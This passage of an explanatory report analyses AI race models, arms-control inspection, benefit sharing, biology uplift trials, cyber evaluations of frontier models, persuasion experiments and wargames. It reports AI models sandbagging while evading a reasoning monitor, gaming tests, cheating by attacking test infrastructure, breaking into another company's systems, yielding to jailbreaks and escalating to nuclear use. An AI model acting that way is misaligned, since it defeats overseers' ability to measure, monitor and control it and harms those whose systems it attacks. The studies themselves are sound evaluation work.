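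Governments also have to guess what p is, and they may disagree. If one government thinks p is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.05, the second expects to gain by cheating. The first, knowing this, has no reason to hold back either. Persuading the least worried frontier state may therefore matter more than further alarming the most worried one.

The example leaves out a lot. Real states are rarely evenly matched, and they choose how carefully to develop AI as well as whether to race. Two racers may be more likely than one to cause a disaster, which may harm some states more than others. There are more than two states, and companies make many of the decisions. States also deal with each other repeatedly, so one might keep its word to avoid later retaliation. This would make agreement easier, unless the race ended in a victory that left the loser unable to retaliate.

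### When a closer race is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which safety is a matter of degree. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions builds the first AI, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of precautions. A team that takes no precautions therefore scores one point higher than it would with full precautions, but it is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

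The teams also differ from the states in the example in how much they mind losing. Enmity of 0 means that a team does not care who succeeds, and enmity of 1 means that it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If capability can be worth up to 2 points, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
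|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams use it to judge when they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the gap between the two best teams. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.75 points ahead can take precautions of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If the gap is only 0.25, the chance rises to 75%.

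More information can sometimes lower the risk. If capability is worth at most 0.5 points and enmity is 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, but 67% when everything is public. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which would be easier between allies than between the United States and China.

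Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe how information can raise or lower the risk in a technology race. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. The wartime race for the first nuclear bomb is a partial example, since fear of a German bomb drove the American project although the Germans were far from having one. A state that learns it is far behind may give up. In their model, public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

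That exception probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2013 model, in which the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. It also shows why the debate over whether AI will bring a sudden, decisive advantage matters for governance. Telling rivals how close they are could be dangerous if a lead of a few months would decide the outcome, but could calm them if it would not.

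The effect of a narrower gap also depends on how hostile the states are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they have learnt how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. But a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader may cut corners while it is still behind, in the hope of gaining an advantage. Letting it catch up would then reduce the shared risk.

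This makes it hard to say whether it is safe to deny technology to a rival. American limits on China's access to chips might leave it so far behind that it has little reason to gamble, but they could make gambling more attractive if they leave it close behind and more hostile. The model cannot show which case applies to China, because nobody has measured hostility or the size of the gap in the model's terms.

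*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making a technology safer can encourage states to deploy riskier versions of it, an effect known as risk compensation. In the race example, two states that trust each other hold back when p = 0.25. If research lowers p to 0.15, each is tempted to race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15%. Safety research is still worth doing, because it helps whenever states would race anyway, but risk compensation is a reason to agree on limits at the same time.

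### Rewards and punishments among imitators

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculate their best move. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move more slowly than unsafe ones, who risk a disaster that would cause them to lose everything they have gained.

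When the final prize is large, the results fall into three zones similar to those in the race example. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, racing is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. When the risk is above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without help. Between these figures, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Adding developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move does not help, although this strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games.

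Punishment can help in the middle zone. A safe developer can punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the safe developer. If the prize is large and the punishment halts both, safe behaviour can win throughout the zone. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose resemble this punishment. When the risk is low, however, punishment can suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone. Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this drawback in several scenarios.

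In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that the evolutionary model leaves out strategic choices and relies on something like natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. They also want a model in which one developer's failure harms the others. These are serious objections when the players are two nuclear powers, which cannot learn by watching dozens of similar states succeed or fail. The evolutionary model fits companies better because there are more of them and they copy each other.

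### Inspection and military secrets

A state that wants to limit itself needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. Inspection can show this, but it may also reveal secrets that the inspecting state could use in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no form of inspection can do both.

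In the race example with p = 0.1, cheating is worth 7 and keeping the agreement is worth 4. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheating state early enough for the other to rejoin the race on equal terms, which leaves the cheating state with only 2. Cheating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3, so both states keep the agreement. But suppose the inspections also expose secrets worth more than 2 to each state. The agreement is then worth less than the 2 each could expect from an open race, and neither will sign it.

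They could try a lighter inspection that exposes almost nothing. If it caught only 40% of cheats, cheating would still be worth 5, and the agreement would fail for the opposite reason.

AI makes this conflict worse in one respect, because an inspector with full access to a model's files might be able to copy the model, while an inspector counting missiles cannot take them. A search for forbidden military uses could also expose how an army plans to fight. Knowing the location and layout of every data centre would help a state planning sabotage.

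Inspectors could check how much computing power a state had used to train an AI model without seeing the model itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a set number of calculations. Regulating computing power has practical advantages because AI chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But the proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and better algorithms keep reducing how much computing a given capability needs. Some researchers would revise the limit as often as every couple of months.

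Testing the model itself would reveal more about the danger, but it would require closer access. It would also leave doubts, since small changes in a test's wording can change the results considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A state could therefore expose valuable secrets and still fail to reassure its rival.

Technology might make the choice less harsh. Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe cloud providers that would classify their customers' computing jobs to spot the training of risky models, and chips with built-in controls, though they caution that the chips need much more research. An intermediary could also examine sensitive material and report only whether a state had complied, but both the United States and China would have to trust it with their most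 valuable technology.

Stafford and Trager show that a leader and a laggard can sometimes avoid a race by sharing technology even when neither can observe the other perfectly, so some agreements may not need perfect inspection. One reason is that a leader that hides a discovery probably has to give up commercial profit from it. This is less reassuring if the state mainly wants a decisive military advantage, because it might be willing to forgo sales to get one.

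### Why security might be enough for frontier states

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider what follows if protection from AI disasters is a public good. Each state would benefit from other states' precautions even if it took none itself, so each would have a reason to free-ride by doing too little.

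Suppose 100 countries could each adopt safety rules at a cost of 1, and each country's rules would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If a disaster would cost each country 30, adopting the rules saves a country only 0.03 on average, so it doesn't adopt them. If all 100 adopted them, the chance would fall by 10 percentage points, and each country would save 3 on average for a cost of 1.

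A frontier state's own rules make more difference to the chance of disaster. If they lowered it by five percentage points, the state's expected loss would fall by 1.5. That is more than the 1 it would give up by adopting the rules, so it would adopt them even if no other state acted. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good by themselves. They expect that great powers might do this by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests.

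Frontier states can also bargain without transferring money or technology, because each wants the other to hold back and can hold back in return. Companies in just two countries build nearly all the leading models, so those two states could reduce much of the risk without waiting for every other state to agree.

This argument is good if both governments think the danger is high and can check on each other. It is weaker in the middle range of the race example, where mutual limits would benefit both states but each would gain more by cheating. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that acting alone could also reinforce the race. A government that fears its rival more than it fears an accident may spend its safety budget on getting ahead.

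Restraint by the United States and China may not be enough if safety depends on the least careful country. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, in which an outbreak anywhere can spread everywhere. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules. Joint restraint by the two countries might prevent the most dangerous new models from appearing, but it would not control what others did with capabilities that had already spread. Other countries also matter to the supply of chips, so the United States has had to coordinate its export controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

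### Why other states may want something in return

For most countries, the drawbacks of safety rules are easier to see than the benefits. The rules could slow the growth of a domestic AI industry or delay access to useful systems, and these countries' own restraint does little to prevent a disaster that begins elsewhere. They would still suffer from such a disaster, and some have fewer resources to cope with it.

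They also have little influence over the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations finding on seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. A government that did not help write the rules may reasonably suspect that they would preserve someone else's lead. In climate negotiations, developing countries raised similar worries about economic growth.

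Benefit sharing could change this calculation. In the example with 100 countries, each country would need a benefit worth at least 0.97 to join. Paying all of them in cash would cost 97, while two frontier states that also stood to lose 30 each from a disaster would together save only 6. Sharing benefits makes sense for the frontier states only if the benefits cost them far less than they are worth to others, or if they need only a few countries to join. Access to an existing AI system might meet the first condition, since serving one more user usually costs much less than building the system.

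Some benefits would need no conditions. AI that helps another country defend its networks or detect a dangerous pathogen also protects the country that shares it. Dennis and colleagues give the example of space surveillance, which the United States shares even with China to prevent satellite collisions. Security alone can explain this kind of sharing. But a frontier state may also share AI to win customers or diplomatic support, so an offer of benefits does not by itself show the state's motive.

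Benefits might also persuade a laggard to stay out of a race. Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries. Nuclear states similarly offered civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Regular payments would not work as well, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying. If the leader made a single large payment instead, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. This is one answer to the commitment problem that led state B to attack in the earlier example.

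A leader in AI can get a laggard to agree not to compete only under some conditions. If early advances bring little benefit, the laggard must be far enough behind. If early advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. A country with no prospect of building frontier AI therefore has little to trade. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology could backfire by bringing a laggard close enough to think it could win.

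### Five objections to benefit sharing

Dennis and colleagues discuss five objections to benefit sharing, including that it may be redundant because AI is already spreading through markets and free downloads. Cost is still a barrier for some people. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model cost about $18, or roughly 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. The redundancy objection is especially serious if sharing is meant to win acceptance of safety rules. In the race example, the benefit of 3 discourages racing only because states that race do not receive it, so offering a model that anyone can download would not give states a reason to accept the rules.

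Benefit sharing may also be too difficult to carry out. Governments and companies would have to make costly transfers, and rich countries have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 2023, only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Potential recipients would have good reason to doubt new promises about AI. Some could not use the benefits anyway, since about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

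A third objection is that sharing could increase the risks it is supposed to reduce, by giving dangerous capabilities to more people and helping more developers join the race. Dennis and colleagues suggest letting users reach a model through a controlled online service, which can restrict what they do with it. This would address misuse better than it would address competition, and it would disappoint governments that want to build and control their own AI.

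The fourth objection is that frontier states may be unwilling to share anything important. They already restrict exports of advanced chips, and they will probably value their lead most when AI is most powerful, which is also when they would most want other countries to accept limits. They could more easily offer money or narrower tools for health or farming, but a government that wanted frontier AI might not consider these a fair exchange.

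Finally, benefits can become a means of coercion. A frontier state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for political concessions. Or a country's public services could come to depend on foreign AI, which the supplier could then threaten to withdraw. Fear of such coercion could keep countries out of an agreement even when the initial offer was generous.

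The objections about redundancy and coercion make it hard to design a good bargain. A benefit that the supplier can withdraw gives the recipient a reason to follow the rules, but it also lets the supplier threaten the recipient. The supplier cannot easily take back digital infrastructure or trained engineers, so these are safer for the recipient but give the supplier little protection if the recipient later breaks the agreement.

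## Trials and tests of AI as help for attackers

How much a government should fear the spread of AI depends on how much AI helps someone who wants to do harm. The quickest way to study this is to test a model alone. Researchers give it questions or tasks and compare its score with those of human experts, and they can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. But an attacker also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical work, and this kind of test doesn't measure whether they can.

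A randomised uplift trial tests whether people do better at a task with AI. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar in ability and motivation, so if the AI group does much better, AI is probably the reason. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone and 30% succeed with AI as well, AI has made success 1.5 times as likely. Such trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

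### Novices in a laboratory

Frontier models tested alone have far surpassed experts on biology questions set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Writing a feasible plan doesn't mean they could carry it out, because an untrained person often lacks skill rather than knowledge, as the Los Alamos paper points out.

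Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on physical laboratory work. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than ten participants.

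The researchers gave 77 participants the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but not AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

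Three core tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA, and produce a virus that does not appear to cause disease. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant gap. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, which were the core three and a measurement task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular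 biology?*, a short account by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

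In the chat records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. A novice may not recognise such mistakes, which may be one reason AI did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

### What the null result rules out

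Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and about 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that there were few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. The upper limit of 2.62 makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chances on a typical task by five or ten. This is good evidence against the idea that anyone with a chatbot could already do a virologist's work. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models, and the trial did not cover trained biologists, who can better judge which answers to trust. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

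In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But it was harder in others, because participants had to work alone, only during the sessions, and for only eight weeks. A patient group that included a scientist would have none of these limits. Fearon's worry about engineered pathogens also concerns a handful of people out of eight billion, and the average result of 153 volunteers is a poor guide to what the most capable and determined people could do.

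### Danger thresholds in biology

A developer that releases new models every few months cannot run a long trial of each one. OpenAI therefore relies largely on tests of the model alone and compares the results with the danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

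OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, rates Astra as High but not Critical in biology. Astra scored about 56% on 322 virology questions, while 36 virologists averaged 22%. It also passed OpenAI's thresholds on two other tests of laboratory problem-solving but fell short on the fourth, scoring 41% against a threshold of 54%.

Astra passed one of the tests only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. It correctly answered 63% of a set of questions about practical know-how, below the 80% mark, but declined to answer many of the rest. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. The rule is sensible, since an attacker might find a way round the refusals, but it means the High rating partly reflects abilities that OpenAI could not rule out. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials might change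 the rating.

OpenAI checked for Critical capability with four tests that asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments with proteins and viruses, most of them unpublished. Astra did not reach the pass mark on any of them. OpenAI set the pass marks with advice from outside experts, and they are preliminary because nobody has established what score would correspond to a real ability to design a new pathogen. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested the model, found that Astra had the highest scores it had seen on two sets of virology questions but did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two others.

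Tests like these can mislead in several ways. In one test, which OpenAI has since dropped, a model had to identify which proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model learned the number from the name of a software setting.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, would be harder to spot. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperformed in the real assessment, but it does make a low score less reassuring.

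### A simulated attack on a company

Cyber tests are closer to the harm they are meant to predict, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, starting with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of the expert-level exercises, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

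In a real intrusion, an attacker must link many such steps. To test whether models can do this, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

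The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Since the gain came from a later version of the same model, a government that tests models only when companies first announce them could underestimate the danger.

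A test range of this kind is easier to attack than a defended network. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers have planted weaknesses along a route they know leads to the end. No security staff watch for intruders, no software blocks suspicious behaviour, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

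Suppose a model would always complete the 32 steps if left alone, but defenders have a 5% chance at each step of noticing it and removing it. It would then finish only about 19% of the time. An attacker who tried five such networks would still have roughly a two-in-three chance of taking over at least one. Good defences at a single company may therefore do more for that company than for a country with thousands of possible targets.

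### How fast the models are improving

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It assigns each cyber exercise the time a human expert would need, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months among the best models. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold.

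Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its exercises had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the exercises could no longer measure the limit of the model's abilities.

The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process in each exercise, to keep results comparable over the years, so the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. But the rapid growth does not seem to be unique to AISI's exercises. Using results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI performance on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time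 of 4.2 months.

### Why OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cyber capability only seven months earlier.

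The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, told it what to achieve, and offered no advice. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in the browser and used them to run commands on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

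Astra also earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but this result may be less reliable because OpenAI suspects that its training data included some of the test material. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version and found two previously unknown flaws.

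*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the tests, supports a more limited conclusion. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. An attacker would need evasion skills on a network with alert defenders, but Astra's success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, almost the same as Sol's.

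These findings are hard to reconcile fully, because OpenAI describes the browser and operating system in its experiments as hardened. The two companies may be using "hardened" differently. OpenAI's definition also requires success against many systems, but the expert-led experiments it has described involved only two targets. The evidence shows a large improvement and an ability to break some widely used products, but it does not show that Astra could disable a rival state's cyberdefences, as Mitre's wonder weapon would.

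Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. This suggests that the company took the danger seriously, though a reputation for unmatched power may also attract customers.

The help an attacker can get from a model also depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, although the public version has further filters. Researchers usually remove such filters in uplift trials to measure what a model can do, so the trials may overstate the help an ordinary user would get.

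The threshold also requires OpenAI to guard against attacks that no user has requested. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI built a simulation with very difficult exercises and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that passing such tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

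### Persuasion against human experts

A hostile government may benefit from changing what people in another country believe. Bengio and colleagues had found that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

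In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then matched them at random with an AI or a human, without telling them which, who tried to persuade them. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, the participant rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. They offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

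| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
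| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. It did not significantly improve their results. In the first two experiments, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

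AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human reply speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

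Accurate and inaccurate versions of these claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when their partner had made things up. This helps propagandists, who can supply as many false claims as the conversation allows. The risk also depends heavily on whether developers train their models to be accurate and to refuse to help with deception.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did with money. Participants talked to AI, talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, or had an unrelated chat. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had the unrelated chat, those who spoke to AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who spoke to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

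Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

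These figures measure shifts in agreement, which may not change how people vote. A 13-point shift may leave someone on the same side of an issue, and someone who changes sides may change back before an election. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. A foreign government would have to reach people and hold their attention for many minutes, perhaps repeatedly. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The results fit Fearon's view that AI is unlikely to make most of a population believe one thing. But an attacker who wants to influence a small group at a particular moment, such as the week before a close vote, may not need a lasting effect.

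### When others can download the same abilities

The AI models in the persuasion experiments, and those that set the records in the cyber tests, were closed, which means their developers keep the trained models private and can monitor users, block requests and cut off access. An attacker can escape these controls by downloading an open-weight model, but it may be less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how much less capable the leading open-weight models are at cyber tasks.

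AISI tested two open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short cyber exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that these open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested during most of 2025.

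Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused an exercise, but it usually complied when the testers asked again. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for DeepSeek's lower ability.

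A state may face enemies that cannot build frontier AI, such as terrorist groups or poor neighbours. If its defenders can use the best closed models, they have about four to seven months to find and repair weaknesses before those enemies can download similar models. AISI calls this period preparation time. If the length of the tasks that models can handle also doubles every 4.7 months, the enemies' models can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best closed models can.

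Whether that is enough time depends on what needs repair. A large software company could fix many flaws in four months. A hospital or water company with old equipment might need years, and would remain exposed for most of them even if the lag doubled.

The lag may also change. If it had applied from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a comparable open model would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Its estimate applies only to cyber capability, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

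A frontier state cannot protect this lead by controlling only its own companies. If the United States kept every American model closed, its enemies could still download Chinese ones. The United States therefore has a security reason to seek an agreement with China on which capabilities developers should not publish. China's government may also fear terrorists and criminals, but open models can bring China users and influence abroad, so it has an economic reason to refuse.

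States outside the frontier are worse off. If their defenders have no access to the best closed models, they get a new capability on the same day as their enemies and have no time to prepare. Early access for defenders would be a valuable form of benefit sharing, but its value would fall as open models caught up, so the supplier would have to renew it with each new model. A government that joined an agreement to get this access would be receiving technology, but it could be joining entirely for security reasons.

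## Crisis simulations with people and with language models

Researchers use wargames to study what leaders would do in a nuclear crisis, because they cannot test this directly, as they can test whether AI helps someone attack a computer network. Players take the parts of leaders or commanders in an invented conflict, read a briefing and decide how to respond. A referee or a set of rules then determines what happens next, and the players respond again.

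### What a wargame can show

A wargame can show which facts players ask for, which options they consider and where they disagree. If researchers run it several times and change one detail, they can see how much that detail matters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI crisis exercises at RAND, recommends games for problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet.

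Simulation outcomes are not forecasts, because designers usually choose a crisis that is serious, even if it is unlikely, and players know that nobody will die. If three out of four groups went to war over a simulated blockade, we could not infer how likely a blockade is, or how likely a real government would be to fight over one. Girven, whose team at RAND has run 52 exercises about AI emergencies, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

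Language models can play far more games than people can, and researchers use them for two purposes. Some use them as cheap substitutes for human players, which works only if the models behave like people. Others study how the models themselves behave, because a government might ask one for advice.

### Early models against human experts

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, none calmed the situation over the course of a simulation, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern. A few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The simulations had no human players, so the results could not show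 whether people would have done better.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with each model simulating a whole team's discussion.

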